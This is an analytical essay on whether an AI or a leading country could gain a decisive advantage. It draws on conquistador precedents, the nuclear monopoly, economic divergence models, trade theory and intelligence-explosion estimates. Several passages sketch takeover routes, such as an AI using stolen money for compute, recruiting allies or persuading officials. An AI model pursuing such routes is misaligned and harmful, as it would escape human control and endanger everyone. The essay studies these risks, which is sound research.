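Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) collects three of the most dramatic historical examples, all from the early sixteenth century. Kokotajlo had argued earlier that a gradual takeoff could still give someone a decisive advantage.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and 16 horses. By August 1521 he had taken Tenochtitlan, the capital of the Mexica (or Aztecs), who dominated central Mexico. In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men ambushed the Inca ruler Atahualpa at Cajamarca in Peru, although tens of thousands of Inca soldiers were camped nearby. Pizarro took a vast ransom, had Atahualpa killed anyway, and entered the Inca capital a year after the ambush. Afonso de Albuquerque, who governed Portugal's possessions in Asia, captured Goa in 1510, then the rich port of Malacca with roughly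 1,200 men, and Hormuz in 1515. These ports gave Portugal a strong hold over trade in the Indian Ocean.

Kokotajlo argues that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly, even with a tiny share of the world's resources and little knowledge of the place it is invading. He thinks the conquerors in his examples had better technology and were more cunning in strategy and diplomacy, but not by much. If a modest advantage was enough for them, an AI might not need godlike abilities to take over.

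Disease makes the two American cases much weaker evidence that greater ability decides a contest. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, and the people there had no immunity. It killed a large part of the population, including Cuitláhuac, the ruler who had just driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac some years before Pizarro's ambush. His sons Atahualpa and Huáscar then fought a civil war over the succession, and Atahualpa had only just won when the Spaniards arrived.

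The Spaniards also had indigenous allies who vastly outnumbered them, as the historian Matthew Restall stresses in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). At the siege of Tenochtitlan, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of people from Tlaxcala and other states that wanted to overthrow the Mexica. Cortés brought horses, steel and guns, but the war was in large part between Mexican powers.

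Kokotajlo could reply that winning allies was part of Cortés's skill, and that a clever AI could recruit people too. This is partly right, since Cortés was good at exploiting other people's quarrels. But the Tlaxcalans had been fighting the Mexica long before he came, and they fought him too before deciding he was useful. A newcomer to a more united country would have had fewer quarrels to exploit.

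Pizarro also had better information. He knew that Cortés had captured the Mexica ruler Moctezuma, and he used the same method on Atahualpa, who had probably never heard of Mexico. Surprise worked much less well afterwards. In 1536 Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had made emperor, led a rebellion that besieged them for months and destroyed several relief columns. Despite the large gap in technology, his forces learned to trap horsemen in narrow mountain valleys and to use captured weapons. They lost, but an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

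### Europeans without military superiority

Albuquerque's victories are harder to attribute to disease, because people in Asia had lived with smallpox for centuries and the Portuguese gained no similar advantage from it. But the Portuguese captured ports and forts, and did not try to conquer the great land empires behind them.

The political scientist J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that before about 1750, Europeans generally had no military superiority over the major powers of Asia and Africa. They did well at sea, where the strongest Asian rulers had few interests to defend. On land they depended on local allies and usually deferred to powerful rulers. He was arguing against historians such as Geoffrey Parker, who attributed European expansion largely to new guns, fortresses and disciplined infantry.

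Several defeats support Sharman. Albuquerque himself failed to take Aden in 1513. A Chinese force under Zheng Chenggong expelled the Dutch from Taiwan in 1662. The English East India Company went to war with the Mughal empire in the 1680s, lost, and had to ask for pardon and pay a fine.

Europeans controlled roughly a third of the world's land in 1800 and more than four fifths by 1914. Much of their conquest came after industry had given them steamships, railways and machine guns. These later conquests are better evidence than the earlier ones that a big lead in technology can decide wars. Whole societies produced that lead, though, and opponents such as Japan copied much of it within a few decades.

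### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until the Soviet test of August 1949. It was also much richer than any rival. On paper this was one of the largest military leads any state has had, yet the Soviet Union tightened its control over eastern Europe and, in 1948, blockaded western Berlin.

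One reason is that the United States had hardly any atomic bombs. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that it had two at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. None was assembled, and a team of 39 people needed two days to put one together. Only about 30 bombers could carry them. During the Berlin crisis, Washington sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning to Moscow, but those planes couldn't drop atomic bombs.

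American planners also doubted that the bombs would force the Soviet Union to surrender, and bombing alone could not occupy the country. In 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon studied a plan to attack 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry and kill as many as 2.7 million people, but that the Soviet Union would probably fight on. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of western Europe.

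The American government had other reasons for holding back. Its citizens wanted their soldiers home, and few of its leaders were willing to start another world war to prevent a future rival from getting the bomb. A more ruthless government might have used its four-year lead differently. Even so, the lead was probably not a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, since the United States might well have failed to dominate the world even if it had tried.

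A lead lasts longer when the follower can neither steal the method nor understand it. The Soviet Union could do both, and it caught up with the United States in building an atomic bomb. Spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave it detailed information about the American design, and its first bomb was close to a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki. Its own physicists could understand what the spies brought, and would probably have built a bomb somewhat later without that information.

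### When an ability gap is decisive

Greater ability matters most when the contest is complicated enough to allow better play than the weaker side can manage, and when the weaker side has little time. Grandmasters did worst against the chess engine in three-minute games, and with more time people found moves that held it off. Atahualpa had one afternoon to respond to the Spanish, while Manco's soldiers had time to learn how to fight cavalry.

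The outcome also depends on what the weaker side has to achieve. An amateur who only wanted a draw could get one against a chess engine that beats the world's best players, because he had found a way to make the position static. A state that only wants to survive may have similar options, such as hiding some of its missiles or cutting a network off from the outside. These defenses don't help if the stronger side can break them or can win without attacking them, for example by persuading the people in charge.

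Early victories are worth more if they bring resources for later ones. Atahualpa's ransom paid Pizarro's men and attracted more Spaniards to Peru, while the American nuclear monopoly brought the United States no comparable resources to use against Moscow. An AI that could use stolen money to buy more computers, and use those computers to make better plans, would be closer to the model in which the lead grows from 2 to 16 in a single round, though it would still have to start with enough to win the first contest.

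A much more able agent could also seek out contests where skill matters and avoid those where numbers matter. This may be the best reason to think a large enough gap would be decisive, even though skill helps only so much in most individual contests. But rivals can choose too, and a defender that knows it is outmatched has good reason to keep the contest simple so that skill matters less.

None of the historical cases isolates the effect of intelligence. The Spaniards, the Mexica, the Inca, the Portuguese, the Americans and the Soviets all had the same kind of brain, but they differed in technology, information, immunity, wealth and political unity. The chess and Go results do isolate skill, but only under rules that neither side can change. Human dominance over other animals involves a real difference in minds, but not between rivals who could bargain with or copy each other. Estimating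 how far a superintelligence could overcome a shortage of factories, soldiers or money therefore requires extrapolating from cases that each lack something important.

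## When a lead grows, and when trade protects the weaker side

Most small economic advantages have shrunk, though in principle they could grow into overwhelming ones, because firms and countries can spend what they win on the next contest. A chess engine can't build on a win this way, since it starts every game with the same number of pieces.

### Why leads usually fade

An inventor has to try many designs that fail. A follower can skip them by buying the finished product and taking it apart, or by hiring the people who made it. During the Industrial Revolution Britain tried to prevent this by banning skilled workers from emigrating and restricting exports of textile machinery. Samuel Slater, who had learned the business in an English cotton mill, left for the United States in 1789 anyway, and by the end of 1790 he had similar machines running in Rhode Island.

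Copying helped Japan and later China to grow faster than the leader for decades. Investment should help followers too, because a country with few machines gains more from an extra one than a country with many, so investors can earn more there. But much less money has flowed to poor countries than this reasoning implies.

These forces can also be very slow. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, compares income per head in Britain and Mali. Britain's was about 5 times higher in 1800 and is about 25 times higher today. Many benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali, but only after Britain had been pulling ahead for a long time.

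### A constant delay and a growing gap

Suppose a follower reaches every level of ability six months after the leader. If ability doubles every 24 months, the leader is only 1.19 times as capable as the follower. If it doubles every six months, the leader is twice as capable, and if it doubles every month, 64 times as capable. Faster growth can therefore widen the gap this much without any sudden jump in ability.

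Coefficient Giving applies the same reasoning to whole economies. At 2 per cent growth a year, a country that is ten years behind has about four fifths of the leader's income. At 18 per cent, the essay's assumed growth rate for a fully automated economy, it has about a fifth.

The essay's central guess is that poor countries would take ten years to catch up with a given level of automation. One reason is that their wages are low. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but not if it replaces one in Malawi who earns $2,000. If machines are ten times as expensive relative to wages as they are in a rich country, and their cost halves every three years, a poor country has to wait about ten years longer before the same robot saves money. Automation might also draw investment away from poor countries. If it makes rich countries more profitable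 places to invest, people in poor countries will send their savings there, and interest rates at home will rise.

With a constant delay, the gap widens only while growth is accelerating. If growth levels off at 18 per cent everywhere, the follower stays at a fifth of the leader's income. If the leader's growth later falls back to normal, the follower still has some years of fast growth ahead and catches up.

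The delay may change, however. In AI Impacts' essay on soft takeoff, Kokotajlo argued that a 30-year technological lead during the industrial era would have been enough to conquer the world. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of four months to three years should then be enough. He thought a well-funded laboratory could keep such a lead, because spies and careless employees would still leak secrets at human speed and investors would tolerate several years without a profit.

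Kokotajlo later decided that he had confused a lead in time with a lead in ideas. Suppose a laboratory has 12 secret ideas and its rival needs a month to rediscover each one, so the laboratory is a year ahead. If AI makes both ten times faster, the rival can catch up in about five weeks, and the laboratory would need 120 secret ideas to stay a year ahead. It might accumulate them if it kept all its discoveries secret and each one helped it find more. But if most new ideas come from published research, they speed up both sides equally and the lead in time shrinks. That lead is more likely to stay constant when it comes from a delay that faster research doesn't shorten, such as an export ban or the time needed to build a power station.

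### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), asks whether the country that leads in AI could become dominant without attacking anyone. Under ordinary exponential growth it couldn't. If two economies both grow 3 per cent a year and one starts twice as large, it will stay twice as large.

Davidson thinks growth could become super-exponential once AI and robots can do all the work that people do. An economy could then spend its output on more workers, who would produce more output to spend on still more workers. He acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. His formula for an economy's output Y after t years is

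Y = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here Y0 is the starting output and k is a constant. The economy's growth rate is k times its current output, so larger economies grow faster. If k is 0.01, an economy with an output of 2 initially grows 2 per cent a year, and one with an output of 1 grows 1 per cent.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
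| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output in year 50, so something would have to slow its growth before then. The smaller economy reaches an output of 2 that year and would then follow the path the larger one took, fifty years late. The delay is again constant, and the initial difference in size determines its length.

The formula assumes each country grows alone, but countries trade. Davidson points out that if the United States, with about 25 per cent of world output, tried to grow by itself, the countries producing the other 75 per cent could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or alliance would need more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. He thinks the United States could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar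 rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, depends on the Dutch company ASML for the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output by two thirds. The United States would still have more than half of world output, and if its output doubled every month, it would make up the loss in about seven weeks. It could also cut its ties gradually, or threaten to stop trading to get better terms. But the losses might be unequal. If a country with 60 per cent of world output lost two thirds of it while the others lost only half of theirs, the two sides would have equal output.

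Davidson takes copying more seriously than any other objection. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, it published a graph showing that the model's answers improved with more computing time. Davidson thinks this graph alone made similar models much easier to build. A company that sells access to its AI also lets rivals train their own systems on the answers, and a company that sells robots can't stop customers from taking them apart.

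He also expects American AI companies to want to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable where it can direct workers and machines, and most of the world's factories are outside the United States. An American AI might tell workers in a German factory how to build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, where they could build more. If several AI companies competed for the factory's business, the Germans might also keep most of the profit. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made its own companies and citizens richer.

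Kokotajlo's point about human speed also applies here. If German engineers had to work out for themselves how a superintelligence had designed a robot, the design might be obsolete before they finished. AI that was only six months old could help them copy the robot, but how much it helped would depend on how far AI had advanced in those six months, which could be by a factor of 1.19 or 64.

Davidson's last objection is that the winning group might itself split. If 51 of 100 people with equal shares of the economy agree to trade only with one another, they can outgrow the other 49. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. Anyone who expects this might refuse to join the first group. Davidson thinks a shared ideology, such as a commitment to democracy, could keep an alliance together, and that a single country's government could stop its own citizens from splitting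 off.

He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their current chip export restrictions to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the leading country might also make the effort. Otherwise, he expects competition among the country's own companies to spread the technology. This is a much weaker claim than the formula suggests, because the leader's growth has most of its effect only after the government has solved the political problem of containing the technology.

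A temporary lead could still have permanent effects. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Davidson imagines a country that has 90 per cent of world output when it becomes possible to use the rest of that energy. If it claims 90 per cent of the solar system's resources, other countries may never catch up, even if they later copy all its technology. He is unsure whether a country could claim a larger share of space than it had of the economy.

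He thinks it is conceivable, but unlikely, that a single company could outgrow the world too. A company with a monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion worth of machines would need to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of productive capital that everyone else owns. Nine doublings would be enough, so if the monopoly lasted nine months, the machines would have to double every month. Davidson estimated that each doubling would take about a year at first.

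### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

Davidson uses one number for the whole economy. Sytsma, in a RAND report on decisive economic advantage, separates how good each side's AI is from how widely each side uses it, so the gap in quality and the gap in use can affect each other. A leader that uses AI more widely learns more from experience and improves its technology, which makes wider use worthwhile. But both gaps also tend to shrink as the follower copies the technology and finds its own uses for it.

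When there are enough chips for everyone, and both gaps would shrink if left alone, the lead grows if

learning × adoption > technology decay × deployment decay

Learning is how strongly wider use improves technology, and adoption is how strongly better technology widens use. The decay rates measure how fast each gap would close by itself.

Suppose each gap closes at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the right-hand side is 0.04. If learning and adoption are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the lead grows. Sytsma measures gaps in logarithms, so doubling a gap turns a twofold lead into a fourfold one. If the two gaps start out equal, a twofold lead falls to 1.41 times in about seven years when learning and adoption are 0.1. When they are 0.3, it grows to fourfold in about seven years and sixteenfold in about fourteen.

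As in the earlier model of conflict, whether a lead grows doesn't depend on its size. A lead can grow even if the leader has no AI that improves itself and the follower is copying the whole time.

A shortage of chips limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but the leader can spend its higher income on more chips. Suppose gaps in technology and in chips both close at 0.2 a year, learning is 0.3, and investment adjusts quickly. In Sytsma's equations, the lead fades if the response of chip investment to income is 0.05 and grows if it is 0.1. In the second case, the shortage protects the leader because the poorer side can't afford the chips it needs to catch up.

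If a better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than rivals can copy the improvements, the technology gap reinforces itself. The lead then always grows in the model, even if learning and adoption are zero. The model does not establish whether real AI research works this way.

Nobody knows most of these values, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader had a temporary head start of 3 to 24 months in each run. The two sides converged in about 20 per cent of runs. In about half, the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years, and 96 per cent of those cases involved self-reinforcing AI progress.

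These percentages mostly reflect the ranges chosen for the model's inputs, and Sytsma warns readers not to treat them as forecasts. The number that determines whether the technology gap reinforces itself could fall anywhere from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. Five eighths of that range is above zero, where a run is certain to diverge. With an upper limit of 0.10 instead, about 40 per cent of runs would have converged. The limit of 0.50 depends on several guesses, including that a quarter of the extra speed a leader gained from automating its research would not spread to its rivals.

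Divergence can also be mild. In the runs where the lead grew but didn't reach 100-fold, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

A longer head start hardly affected how many runs converged, but it made the diverging ones more extreme. When investment adjusted quickly, lengthening the head start from 3 to 24 months raised the share of 100-fold gaps from 46 to 62 per cent. Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. Moderately strong measures to restrict the leader's technology and chips prevented a 100-fold gap in 67 per cent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only 6 per cent of those with it.

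The model leaves out some of the forces that might restore balance. It assumes that copying closes the same fraction of a gap each year, whatever the gap's size. A follower with more to copy might catch up faster, and Sytsma notes that the lead would then level off at some very large size. The model also leaves out trade in goods and services. Trade could make both sides richer, but he suggests that a follower that can import the leader's products might have less reason to develop its own AI.

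### What comparative advantage promises

A follower doesn't necessarily become poorer when a lead grows. If its income doubles while the leader's rises a hundredfold, it is still twice as rich as before. The principle of comparative advantage suggests that the follower could gain from trading with the leader, even if the leader does everything better.

David Ricardo's 1817 theory of comparative advantage concerns what each side gives up to make something. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* gives the example of a person who can make either a hamburger or a cat video with 10,000 joules of energy. An AI can make a hamburger with 5 joules and a video with 20. With the energy it takes to make a video, the AI could make four hamburgers, but the person could make only one. So the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead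 of 20,000, and the AI gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

Both sides gain at any price between one and four hamburgers, although the theory doesn't determine which price they will agree on. The AI will never pay more than four, because it can make the video itself. If the person wanted payment in energy, the AI would offer at most 20 joules for work that took 10,000. Trade helps the person in this example only because they already have 10,000 joules to spend. Someone who had to buy all their energy from the AI would soon run out.

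### When wages fall too low

The economics writer Noah Smith has argued that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better than them at everything, a claim that *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes and disputes. Smith's reasoning depends on computing power being scarce. Suppose that in one hour an AI chip can either do ten hours' worth of human bookkeeping or earn $1,000 by designing drugs. Using the chip for bookkeeping would then cost $100 for every hour of human work it replaced, so a human bookkeeper could charge almost $100 an hour.

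Econlib, an economics website, published a similar argument in May 2026. In its example, a master weaver is better than an apprentice at winding yarn but leaves it to the apprentice, because an hour of the master's time is worth more at the loom.

But chips, unlike master weavers, can be manufactured in greater numbers. If chips become so plentiful that an extra hour on one earns only $10, the bookkeeper can charge no more than $1. The article cites a 2025 model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which wages converge to the cost of the computing power that could replace the worker. The article also reports that the cost of running an AI as good as GPT-3.5 fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024.

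The Econlib article argues that physical limits will stop this decline. It compares the spacing between transistor gates on today's chips, about 48 nanometres, with the width of a carbon atom, about 0.34 nanometres, and concludes that only a 140-fold improvement is possible. But 140 is a ratio of lengths, so the number of transistors on a flat chip could in theory rise by its square, or almost 20,000-fold. The article's other argument, that computing stays scarce because lower prices create new uses for it, is more convincing. It implies that wages depend on whether demand for computing grows faster than supply.

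*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that people and AI are far from perfect substitutes, so each can specialise. It therefore expects people to avoid the fate of horses, which lost most of their work to engines. But it accepts a reader's objection that comparative advantage guarantees people some work, but not enough pay to buy food. Horses could still have pulled carts after lorries arrived, but the work was no longer worth the cost of their hay.

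Food could also become more expensive, because growing it and running AI may require the same land and energy. Suppose a field produces $2,000 worth of crops a year but would be worth $50,000 a year as a site for solar panels that power AI. If the family farming the field owns it, they can rent it out and buy much more food than they grew, but if they are tenants, they will lose it. After wages have collapsed, what people own could matter much more than what they can do. The same goes for countries. A weak country with valuable copper mines might do very well as long as it kept control of them.

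### Trading or taking

Comparative advantage shows that two sides can do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but it doesn't compare trade with theft. Suppose a powerful country could earn $10 billion a year by trading with a weaker one, or $100 billion a year by taking its land. Trade is still better than nothing, but the powerful country would give it up if it cared only about money and could take the land cheaply enough. Its own morals or laws may stop it, as may other countries or a defender able to make conquest expensive.

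Trade and seizure can also go on together. European colonists in North America bought furs and deerskins from Native Americans for generations, and Massachusetts for a time accepted their shell beads as legal money. Some of the trade was profitable for both sides, but it didn't stop the colonists from taking most of the Native Americans' land once they wanted it more than the furs.

### Why people don't trade with ants

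People who expect a superintelligence to ignore or destroy us sometimes say that we don't trade with ants. Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, replies that we would if we could. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects away from crops, or look for leaks inside walls, and we can't force them to do most of this work.

She estimates that a million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 if they accepted sugar, and she allows $5 for their wages. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a small animal's carcass, while a small cafeteria might end up with 50 grams of crumbs on its floor. So the ants could clean the floor for $5 a day, compared with about $35 an hour for a human cleaner.

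Grace thinks we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or what we would give in return, and they may not remember a promise or be able to keep one. Even a simple agreement would benefit both sides. For example, we could put a plate of honey in the garden if they all left the house. An AI could tell us what it wanted, so people and AI wouldn't face this obstacle.

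One reply is that ants lack more than language. An ant can't understand what a leak is or why anyone would want to find it, so it would need a much better mind to do most of the jobs on Grace's list. People can understand a wide range of tasks, and they might be useful to an AI even if they couldn't follow most of its thinking. But they might not stay useful. Grace concedes that ants can do things we can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can. People would then be less useful to AI than ants would be to us if we could talk to them.

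Communication seems necessary for trade, but it is clearly not enough. Another reader pointed out that we communicate quite well with dogs and horses, but we own them instead of trading with them. A film studio may earn millions from a trained dog and give it only biscuits in return. When animals don't behave as we like, we breed ones that do, and if a machine does the job more cheaply, we stop keeping the animals.

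Some animals can bargain with people. At a temple in Bali, monkeys steal visitors' glasses and phones and return them in exchange for food. The visitors are much more intelligent, but they give more food than they would like because the monkeys have their belongings. Countries that fell behind in AI would have much more to bargain with, including mines, factories, skilled workers and slightly older AI. They could also trade with one another, which none of these animals can do. Their position would weaken as the leader learned to make what they sold or found substitutes for it.

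Trade with the followers would also give them products to copy, as Davidson's German factory shows. A leader that wanted to stay ahead would therefore have to give up some of the gains from trade, which could be enormous in a rapidly growing economy.

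## Whether AI research could open such a gap

A company that sells its best AI gives rivals something to copy. If the company instead kept that AI in-house and used it to design a better one, much as Good imagined in 1965, a small lead might become a large gap before rivals had a product to copy. This depends on whether each improvement speeds up the next. Researchers now have some data on that, but it isn't very good.

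### The feedback loop

AI research involves thinking of ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. As AI becomes able to do more of this work, a laboratory gains research capacity without hiring anyone. It uses that capacity to help build the next AI, which can take on more tasks or do the same ones on fewer chips, giving the laboratory still more capacity to build the generation after that.

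Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a laboratory can use a better program almost immediately, while it may take years before a factory can make better chips. If the loop enormously accelerated AI progress through better software alone, the result would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

AI could supply a very large research workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a test of AI research skills, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could produce 20 million days of research work every day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, so their low estimate is equivalent to 2 million researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies. But their estimate assumes that an AI as good as an expert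 would cost no more to run than today's models. OpenAI would also have to stop serving its customers to use all this capacity for research.

### Returns to research effort

Economists have an equation for how research effort turns into progress. Applied to AI software, it is

rate of change of A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, such as how much an AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from having more researchers at once, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

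Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β. Suppose the quality of the software first doubles in six months:

| λ | β | r | Months taken by the first four doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
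| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 |

If r is below 1, ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a constant percentage rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates until r falls, which it must eventually do because physical limits cap how good software can get.

The threshold for r is 1, as it is for k in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor, but r describes research that AI does without people. Naam's estimate that the loop is five to ten times too weak applies to today's laboratories, where people still do much of the work. The estimate could therefore be right even if r is above 1.

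### Estimates of r

Most of the evidence comes from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which used the number of published papers in three fields of AI as a measure of research effort and compared it with how quickly software in each field became more efficient. Its central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent range lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it runs from 1.07 to 3.21. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) also lists an estimate of 0.83 from computer chess.

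Chan and colleagues calculate what would happen after full automation if r stayed as high as Ho and Whitfill's estimates and nothing else slowed progress. They average the results for the three fields, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress reaches ten times today's pace after about a year and a half.

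A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, but people working at the same time usually duplicate some of each other's work, so Ord and Tadepalli both assume λ is at most 1. With a λ of 1 and the same r, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is still very fast.

The estimates of r have deeper problems. Counting papers in one field misses ideas from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to research on computer vision. The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress counted as the result of better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. But the estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching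 it to use tools, which would make r too low.

The equation may also fail at such speeds. Economists developed it for economies in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, not a hundredfold in a year or two. If research effort, E, were infinite, the equation would give infinite progress immediately, but even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for some experiments to finish before planning others.

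### Computing power and other frictions

AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, and a million of them would have to share what the laboratory has. Ho and Whitfill guess that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research output and people for one third. With that split, adding AI researchers without adding chips cuts the effective value of r to a third. Their highest central estimate falls from 1.9 to about 0.6, which is too low for an explosion.

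That calculation assumes a particular relationship between chips and researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure it with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, but the two models they fitted gave opposite answers. In one, research labour can replace computing power. In the other, useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and extra researchers can't make up for a shortage of chips. Nobody knows which model is closer to the truth. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, but small experiments may miss methods that work well only in large models.

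A shortage of chips could also limit an explosion without preventing it. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* discusses a common economic formula in which chips and researchers can only partly replace each other. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress at most about 30 times as fast, well above the tenfold speed-up. But if chips and researchers were much harder to substitute for each other, the same formula could limit progress to only twice its original speed.

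Training data might run short too. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have got around this by training models on tasks whose results can be checked, and Patel expects this method to work for AI research too. It suits biology less well because many experiments are slow and expensive.

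A critic of Patel's argument objected that most of the difficulty lies in deciding what to measure and in finding data that teaches it. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) describes an experiment comparing training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Better data explained more of the progress in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, than better designs did. Patel doesn't think this counts against automation. The data improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples, and an AI that could do the rest of their job could presumably do that too. This is a good reply for pre-training, but it applies less to teaching AI skills that have no clear test.

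There is little direct evidence about tasks that are hard to automate. Nobody has measured which tasks will remain for people, or how much those tasks will slow everything else. Tom Davidson and colleagues have shown in theory that explosive growth is possible despite such tasks if automation spreads fast enough, but their model includes automated research on hardware as well as software. There is also little evidence about slow processes. A large training run can take three months or more, and it isn't clear how far developers can avoid this delay by training more efficiently or by repeatedly improving an existing model.

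### Why generation time matters

Waiting for training runs affects the mathematics of an explosion more than it might seem to. The generation time is the length of one cycle of the loop, for example from when one AI starts work on its successor to when the successor starts work itself. Most models of self-improvement treat progress as continuous, so they have no generation time. In the calculation of the tenfold speed-up, the ninth doubling takes only about two weeks, and software quality becomes infinite after about 19 months.

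Nobody expects progress to become literally infinite. But Ord proves that when progress comes in separate steps, it can become infinite within a finite time only if the time per step shrinks toward zero quickly enough. Making each improvement larger is not enough. If every step takes at least some fixed time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount.

Ord's example comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 made much the same argument as Yudkowsky about engineers running on the computers they improve. In Solomonoff's version, the first doubling of speed takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings occur by the end of year 4.

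Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because somebody has to build and test the new machine:

| Doubling | Year completed, with no minimum | Year completed, with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 3.875 | 4 |
| 6 | 3.94 | 4.25 |

With the minimum, computer speed doubles five times by the end of year 4, a 32-fold gain instead of an infinite one. After that, speed increases 16-fold every year, so by the end of year 5 the computers are 512 times as fast as at the start.

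A long generation time doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Suppose each new AI's ability equals the previous AI's ability plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, ability rises to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. If each step takes six months, ability grows 1,806-fold in two years, even though the steps never get shorter. The tenfold speed-up could therefore still happen with three-month training runs if each new model were several times better than the one before.

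Ord expects an intelligence explosion to go through phases. At first, AI improves at the steady percentage rate that human researchers can manage. As AI takes over their work, the time between AI generations shrinks and the growth rate climbs. When that time can't shrink any further, progress settles at a much higher percentage rate. Finally, progress slows as AI approaches some limit. That limit might be the best possible intelligence, but it could easily be something lower, such as the most that silicon chips or the available training data allow.

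The acceleration doesn't have to go on for long to matter. If automation made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed the same, each year would still bring as much progress as a decade at the old pace.

### How much research AI already does

Anthropic reports that AI wrote 80 per cent of its code in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. AI completed a much smaller share of the company's research and development with only high-level supervision, though that share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June, Anthropic wrote of an AI that could design its own successor without help, "We are not there yet".

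OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports similar findings. By mid-August, AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. Before June, they had worked fewer hours in total than the people. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day. OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028.

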